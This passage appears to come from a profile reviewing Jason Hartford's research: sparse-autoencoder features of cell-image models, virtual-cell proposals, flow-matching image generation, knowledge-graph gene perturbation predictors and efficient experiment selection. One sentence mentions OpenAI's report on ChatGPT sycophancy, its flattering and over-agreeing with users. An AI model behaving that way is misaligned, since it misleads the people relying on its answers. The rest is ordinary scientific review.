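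ICFL loses some subtle effects while preserving those that are easy to see. This is a serious limitation for drug discovery, where the subtle effects are often the ones nobody has noticed yet. Both the representations and their reconstructions also identify the experimental batch very well, so some of the extracted concepts describe laboratory conditions instead of the cells. For instance, some features responded to light leaking into the microscope.

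The group then compared ICFL with 964 features that experts had designed by hand for CellProfiler, a widely used program for analysing cell images. For each silenced gene, they found the most selective feature from each set. ICFL's features were almost as selective as the hand-designed ones, even though the method was not given definitions of cell structures such as the nucleus. Across genes, the best scores from the two sets had a correlation of 0.71. The group takes this as a sign that both sets capture similar patterns. The correlation could also arise because silencing some genes changes the cell's appearance more than silencing others, which would make those changes easier for any method to detect.

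The most detailed test concerned a feature associated with disabling genes for adherens junctions, the structures that hold neighbouring cells together. Cells without working junctions become small, round and isolated. CRISPR doesn't work in every cell, so a picture usually also contains some normal-looking cells. The group compared each patch of the picture with the feature's direction to make a heatmap, which was bright where the two matched.

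An expert labelled 124 cells in five pictures, 93 as perturbed and 31 as unperturbed. The heatmap highlighted all 93 perturbed cells and was dark over 27 of the 31 unperturbed ones. The network had never received labels for individual cells, and labelling them by hand is slow, so a reliable method of this kind would be useful. But the test used only five pictures, which the group chose from those that matched the feature most strongly.

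The heatmaps also showed that the feature responds to more than just the cells. The brightest areas formed rings around the perturbed cells, where the actin that gives a cell its shape would normally extend, and the empty background was as bright as the perturbed cells. Features linked to some other genes, such as PLK-1, responded mainly to areas without cells. These perturbations do cause gaps between cells, but a biologist would be wrong to read such a feature as a property of individual cells.

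### Does the model use these concepts?

A feature can correlate with a biological concept without playing any part in the model's computation. Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge this and offer some indirect evidence that their features do play a part. In the larger model, the encoder works with 1,664 dimensions but passes only 512 on to the decoder, which produces the image. They split each representation into the part that reaches the decoder and the part that doesn't. Probes for genetic perturbations were as accurate on the part that doesn't reach the decoder as on the whole representation. On the part that does, they were less accurate than on a random set of 512 dimensions. The information about perturbations therefore lies mostly where the model can use it only for internal processing. This fits the idea that the model's computation uses these features, but does not prove it.

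A stronger test is to switch a feature off and see how the model's predictions change. Kendiukhov did this for 50 features of Geneformer that matched known biological functions. For a typical feature, the predictions changed 2.36 times as much for genes with the matching function as for other genes. This suggests that a model can use features of this kind, though Kendiukhov chose features with rich biological labels.

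The same study found that the models had learned which genes are active together but little about which genes control others, a limit that bears directly on Hartford's interest in causes. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov used data from experiments that suppressed these genes one at a time, and checked whether the features responded specifically to the genes that each factor controls. They did so for only 3 of 48 factors, or 5 of 48 when the autoencoders learned from several tissues.

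A dictionary can only reveal what the underlying model has learned. Recursion's models have the advantage of training on images of deliberately perturbed cells, but filling in hidden patches doesn't require them to learn which perturbation caused which effect.

Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, notes that sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than linear probes. But a sparse autoencoder can find new concepts, whereas a probe needs labels for a known one. *Position* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, makes this the main argument for sparse autoencoders, and argues that researchers should use them to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. By that standard, Hartford's use of them is sensible.

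Someone must then interpret and check thousands of features, which is difficult. The Boltz-1 study tried to predict which features would be interpretable before running a full evaluation. This cut the number of evaluations per interpretable feature by a factor of about 4.4, but found just over half of the interpretable features. In language models, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) left sparse autoencoders out of its main results because they produced too much noise on prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, includes a sparse autoencoder but describes it as an initial step, not a validated tool for discovery. That description also fits Hartford's paper, which recovers concepts that experts can recognise. This is a necessary check, but the paper does not report a new biological finding that a later experiment confirmed.

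### Interpretability as a tool for science

Donhauser and colleagues distinguish their approach from causal representation learning in two ways. Causal representation learning looks for a small number of variables that explain the data, while their dictionary has more directions than the representation has dimensions, with only a few active at once. Causal representation learning also tries to build a model that people can interpret from the start, whereas they interpret an existing model. In Hartford's 2022 paper with Ahuja and Bengio, "sparse" meant that a perturbation changes few latent variables, but here it means that few features describe each picture. The new method works on a large model of real data, but it has no guarantee of identifiability, so its features may not correspond to the real causes of a cell's appearance.

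On his homepage, Hartford describes his work as building tools for scientific discovery from complex data. His interest in interpretability follows from that, since he wants to look inside models to learn about cells. The 2025 paper includes the hope that later versions could reliably explain how a perturbation acts on a cell, though this will take more reliable methods. In November 2025 he presented this work, together with the scaling of masked autoencoders, in a seminar at Manchester.

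Hartford's one known public remark on AI safety is a Bluesky post from 3 May 2025 about OpenAI's report on sycophancy in ChatGPT, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. He commented that reward specification is hard, meaning that it is difficult to define a training score that captures what people want.

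## Simulating cells and choosing experiments, at Valence Labs and Manchester

In October 2024 Hartford became a Dame Kathleen Ollerenshaw Fellow at Manchester and kept his post at Valence Labs. The fellowship lasts five years and, according to the University of Manchester's *Open fellowship calls*, is a step towards an independent academic career. His Manchester profile gives no end date for the Valence post, and he listed both employers on a June 2026 paper.

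Hartford is one of several principal investigators in Manchester's Centre for AI Fundamentals, a project that the university lists as running from October 2021 to September 2026. He also belongs to the Generative Biology group of the Gen AI hub, which connects researchers at several British universities. Magnus Rattray leads the group, which seeks collaborations that apply generative models to biology and also supports data collection. Hartford says in *Meet the researcher* that in biology "you really have to go out and actively collect the right data", whereas text and pictures accumulate on the internet as a by-product of everyday life. He hopes the hub will allow larger and longer projects, which he thinks have worked well in industry.

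Hartford invites prospective PhD students to contact him through his homepage. He works with Anish Dhir, a research fellow at University College London (UCL) who applies causal methods to biological systems, and with Jake Fawkes, a UCL researcher who interned at Valence Labs.

### What a virtual cell should do

Much of Hartford's recent work contributes to the virtual cell, a computer model meant to predict how cells respond to perturbations. In December 2025 he gave an invited talk, *Dissecting the Causal Anatomy of a Virtual Cell*, at a NeurIPS workshop. The fullest account of the programme is *Virtual Cells*, a position paper by Emmanuel Noutahi, Hartford and colleagues (May 2025). Hartford, Noutahi and Berton Earnshaw are its corresponding authors.

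About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail to gain approval, and a good simulation of a human cell could expose some of these failures earlier. A cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, too many to simulate individually. Noutahi and colleagues propose learning the cell's behaviour from experiments instead, and set three requirements, which they call predict, explain and discover.

To predict, the model must give a perturbation's effect on the whole cell, including its shape and gene activity, not just on the protein that a drug binds. It should predict the change from the cell's state before the perturbation, because a drug that blocks a protein does little in a cell where that protein is inactive.

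To explain an effect, the model must trace it to a small set of interactions between molecules. The explanation need not match textbook accounts, but it must lead to experiments that could prove it wrong. Noutahi and colleagues also accept looser kinds of explanation, such as two genes lying close together in a learned representation. This makes the requirement easier to meet, perhaps too easy, because closeness in a representation does not establish cause and effect.

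To discover, researchers or software agents use the model to choose experiments that might contradict it, run them in the laboratory, and correct the model when it is wrong. The idea comes from Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories.

The cancer drug vorinostat illustrates all three. A virtual cell could predict that vorinostat raises the activity of genes that suppress tumours, and explain that it does so by blocking enzymes that help keep DNA tightly packed. It could then suggest combining vorinostat with a drug that damages DNA, since loosely packed DNA is more exposed. Biologists already know all this, and the paper reports no new discovery.

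Noutahi and colleagues acknowledge that much is still missing. The ideal training data would follow the same cells before and after a perturbation, but such data are still rare. Tools such as AlphaFold predict protein structures only as static snapshots, and simulating how molecules move takes so much computation that it is still feasible only for small parts of the cell. Nobody has a dependable way to pick out the few interactions that matter. The field also needs tests that cover many cell types, perturbations and kinds of measurement, and that measure biological insight as well as accuracy.

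### Generating images of perturbed cells

Jones, Noutahi and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy*, took up the first requirement for microscope images, with Hartford as last author. Cells that receive the same treatment still differ, so the model has to learn a whole distribution of images and not just an average one:

P(x | i, b)

Here *x* is an image, *i* is the perturbation and *b* is the experimental batch.

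The batch can act as a confounder. Suppose a drug reduces the average area of cells by 10 units. In batch A, untreated cells average 100 and treated cells 90. In batch B, where conditions favour growth, the averages are 140 and 130. If 80 per cent of the treated cells come from batch B and 80 per cent of the untreated cells from batch A, the overall averages are 122 for treated cells and 108 for untreated ones. The drug then seems to enlarge cells by 14 units, although comparing cells within either batch gives the correct answer of −10.

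Valence Labs' *Virtual Cells for Microscopy Assays*, a post about the research, connects this to a standard formula in causal inference:

P(x | do(i)) = Σ P(x | i, b) P(b)

The sum runs over the batches, and "do" marks a perturbation that the experimenter imposed. A batch's weight doesn't depend on how many treated cells it contains, which removes the confounding. The formula can't correct for other differences between treated and untreated cells inside a batch.

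To learn the distribution, the group used flow matching, a method for turning one kind of image into another in small steps. In the usual version, training pairs a real image x₁ with an image of pure random noise x₀, and blends them:

xₜ = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₀

A network receives the blend, the value of *t*, the perturbation and the batch, and learns to predict the direction from noise to image, x₁ − x₀. To generate a new image, the program starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes small steps in the predicted direction.

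The CellFlux models, the best before this work, start from an image of untreated control cells, which every batch includes, and transform it into an image of perturbed cells. CellFlux's developers argued that batch effects made this approach necessary, but it assumes that a perturbation transforms cells in the same way in every batch. Jones and colleagues instead started from noise, gave the network a label for the batch, and counted untreated cells as one more kind of perturbation.

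### The simpler route wins

The group scored the models mainly by Fréchet inception distance (FID) and kernel inception distance (KID). Both pass the real and generated images through Inception, an older image-recognition network, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. FID summarises each set of images by the mean *m* and covariance *S* of these numbers and computes

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

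where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. KID avoids the assumption that a mean and covariance are enough. It uses a similarity score *k*, here the cube of a scaled dot product plus one, and compares similarity within the two sets with similarity between them:

KID = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(r, g)]

where *r* and *r′* are real images and *g* and *g′* are generated ones. Lower is better on both measures. FID depends on the number of images, so it is only useful for comparing models on the same test.

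The table gives results on RxRx1, a public collection of images of human cells in which researchers partly silenced one gene at a time. KID values are multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Starts from | Training computation (10¹⁸ operations) | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CellFluxV2 | Control cells | 6.89 | 19.0 | 9.30 |
| Jones and colleagues, small network | Control cells | 4.70 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
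| Same network, short training | Noise | 3.93 | 12.3 | 3.90 |
| Same network, longer training | Noise | 15.7 | 9.90 | 1.52 |
| Jones and colleagues, large network | Noise | 118 | 9.07 | 0.84 |
| Other real images, for comparison | – | – | 8.11 | −0.08 |

The best model improved on CellFluxV2 about twofold on FID and elevenfold on KID. Across three public datasets, the group reports gains of roughly twofold on FID and tenfold on KID. Most of the improvement came from starting with noise, since the small network did far better that way even with less computation. The large network used over seven times as much computation as the small network's longer run, but improved FID by less than one point.

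A shortage of control images probably explains much of the difference. RxRx1 has only 200 per experiment, 160 of them for training. A model that transforms control images in a fixed way can produce at most one image per control for each perturbation. Jones and colleagues found that such models also overfit easily.

The result is slightly at odds with the 2025 position paper, which recommended predicting changes from the cell's initial state. The new model can still do something similar by running a control image backwards into noise, then forwards again with a perturbation label, to show how that particular cell might look after treatment. This gave a slightly worse FID of 10.4 but a better KID of 0.64. The group calls these images counterfactual but makes no causal claim for them. The batch label works only for batches in the training data, so a new experiment would need another description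 of its conditions, perhaps one computed from its control images.

### Realistic pictures of the wrong drug

For drug discovery, the model has to predict the effects of compounds that are not in its training data. The group tested this on eight held-out compounds from BBBC021, a set of images of breast-cancer cells. A version of their model that received no information about the compound scored an FID of 22.7, compared with 42.0 for the original CellFlux, which received the compound's structure. Of the earlier models, only CellFluxV2 did better, at 19.2.

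Valence Labs calls this the most glaring problem with the standard scores. A model can rank near the top by generating realistic cells without any information about the drug. Adding a description of each compound from MolGPS, a large model of molecular structure, improved the FID only to 18.5. In the post, Valence Labs rates the results on new compounds as consistently at least as good as CellFluxV2's, but this is true only for FID. On KID, CellFluxV2 scored 8.0 and the best new model 9.9. The version with no drug information was slightly worse on KID than even the original CellFlux.

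The scores on familiar perturbations have the opposite problem, because they are now so close to those of real images that they leave little room to measure progress. Networks other than Inception separate the models better. Direct measurements of the cell nucleus show that generated nuclei match real ones in size and shape but not in fine texture. The test images are small crops centred on one nucleus, so they can't show whether a drug changes how cells arrange themselves. Valence Labs wants new benchmarks that measure usefulness in drug discovery, which seems right, since neither FID nor KID measures whether the model would help anyone choose a drug.

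### Predicting the effect of disabling a gene

A simple method also did surprisingly well on a different kind of data. In *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors*, Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026) tried to predict how disabling one gene changes the activity of all the others when the training data include no experiment on that gene. Deep-learning models have often done worse at this than averaging all the training experiments.

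Their method relies on a knowledge graph, a network that links genes with known relationships, such as genes whose proteins interact. To predict the effect of disabling a gene, it averages the measured effects of disabling its neighbours:

predicted change = (1/n) Σ (change after disabling neighbour j)

If disabling three neighbours changed the activity of another gene by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the prediction is their average, 0.4. The reasoning is that proteins work together in larger structures, so breaking any part of a structure should have a similar effect. If a structure failed completely whenever a part was missing, disabling either of two genes that serve only that structure would have the same effect. Real cells don't fit this description exactly, but the assumption seems to hold well enough for many genes.

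The group used the Replogle datasets, which cover four human cell lines, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual changes. They also measured identification, which is how often a prediction is closer to the right experiment than to another one. Chance is 0.5. The ceiling in the table is an estimate of how well a repeat of the same experiment would score.

| Cell line | Correlation | Ceiling | Identification | Ceiling |
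|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.817 | 0.989 |
| RPE1 | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.629 | 0.969 |
| HepG2 | 0.478 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.910 |
| Jurkat | 0.490 | 0.648 | 0.718 | 0.964 |

The neighbour average had a higher correlation than every more complex model in the comparison except TxPert, another Valence Labs model, which passes the same kind of graph through a neural network. It came close to the ceiling for about 60 per cent of genes and did worst on genes whose loss has only a weak effect. RPE1 has the highest correlation but the lowest identification score, so many of the correct predictions for RPE1 are probably about changes that disabling almost any gene would cause.

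Knowledge graphs are incomplete, and some neighbours are unhelpful. The group therefore used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen3-4B, to edit the list of neighbours. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward had three equal parts: a readable answer, changes that were possible given the data, and a better correlation than the original list produced.

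The trained model beat the plain graph on all four cell lines and roughly matched TxPert. On HepG2 it reached a correlation of 0.486, against 0.485 for TxPert and 0.478 for the graph alone. On K562 the correlation rose from 0.593 before training to 0.617 halfway through. It still reached 0.608 on K562 when training left out that cell line, so some of what the model learned carries over between cell types. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model given the same instructions without the training, raised the correlation on two cell lines and lowered it on the other two.

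These gains are small for the computation required, which was 192 hours on four high-end processors. Fawkes and colleagues present the language model as a proof of concept rather than a practical choice. The plain average is the more useful result because it takes little computation and gives other researchers a demanding baseline. Neither version works on a new cell line without prior experiments on that line. In a separate paper, *f-Trajectory Balance*, Fawkes and Hartford (2026) derived a family of loss functions for tuning generative models that lets researchers choose between covering many good answers and concentrating on a few.

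### Choosing which experiments to run

Hartford expects simulation to produce most hypotheses eventually, with laboratories mainly checking them. Valence Labs puts it more bluntly, aiming to make the laboratory a place "to validate, not to search". Until models are good enough, researchers have to choose which experiments to run and which outcomes to predict. *Efficient Biological Data Acquisition through Inference Set Design* (Neporozhnii, Roy and colleagues, 2024) addresses this choice. Hartford was the last author, and the other co-author was Emmanuel Bengio of Valence Labs. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

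"Efficient Biological Data Acquisition through Inference Set Design" considers a company that needs a result for every compound in a fixed library and can measure some and predict the rest. The company can improve its results by measuring the compounds that are hardest to predict, because the model then has to predict only the easier ones. The usual advice is instead to measure the compounds that would improve the model most.

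Suppose a library has 1,000 compounds, and the model is right 99 per cent of the time on 900 easy ones and 50 per cent of the time on 100 hard ones. If the laboratory measures 100 at random, about 90 hard and 810 easy ones remain, and the model gets about 53 wrong. If it measures the 100 hard ones, the model gets 9 wrong. Accuracy for the whole library is 99.1 per cent when the laboratory measures the hard compounds, compared with 94.7 per cent when it chooses at random, although the model is no better.

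Nobody knows in advance which compounds are hard, so in each round the laboratory measures those for which the model's predictions are least certain. The group then retrains the model on all the results so far.

The difficult part is knowing when to stop, because nobody can check predictions for compounds that remain unmeasured. The group's solution is to check the model's predictions for each new batch against the measurements. Since the batch contains the least certain cases, accuracy on the rest should be at least as high. This requires only that more confident predictions are right at least as often as less confident ones, which held in all their experiments. The estimated accuracy for the library is

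(number measured + batch accuracy × number unmeasured) / total

With 600 of 1,000 compounds measured and 96 per cent accuracy on the latest batch, the estimate is 98.4 per cent. Accuracy on a small batch could be this high by luck, so the method replaces the 96 per cent with a cautious lower bound. For a batch of 100 and a 5 per cent risk of error, the bound is about 89 per cent and the estimate falls to 95.7 per cent. If the target is 98 per cent, the laboratory continues measuring compounds.

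The savings depended heavily on the data. On QM9, a database of 134,000 small molecules, the task was to predict whether an electronic property was above or below the median. The method reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy after measuring 30 per cent of the molecules. Accuracy on separate test molecules was about the same as with random selection, which confirms that the gain came from removing hard cases rather than from a better model.

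The task was much harder with cell images, where the group tried to predict which compounds have effects similar to disabling particular genes. On a public dataset with 1,674 compounds, the method was barely better than random selection, probably because there were too few compounds to learn from. On Recursion's own data, with 102,855 compounds, it beat the alternatives and reached the 98 per cent target after measuring about 80 per cent of them. Avoiding a fifth of the experiments is worthwhile at that scale, but the laboratory must still run most of them.

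The calculation also assumes that every measurement is correct, which Neporozhnii and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in biology. Compounds with erratic results are hard to predict, so the method tends to select them for laboratory testing and then treats a single noisy reading as correct. The real accuracy of a finished screen could therefore be lower than the estimate. The researchers suggest modelling measurement noise as a next step.
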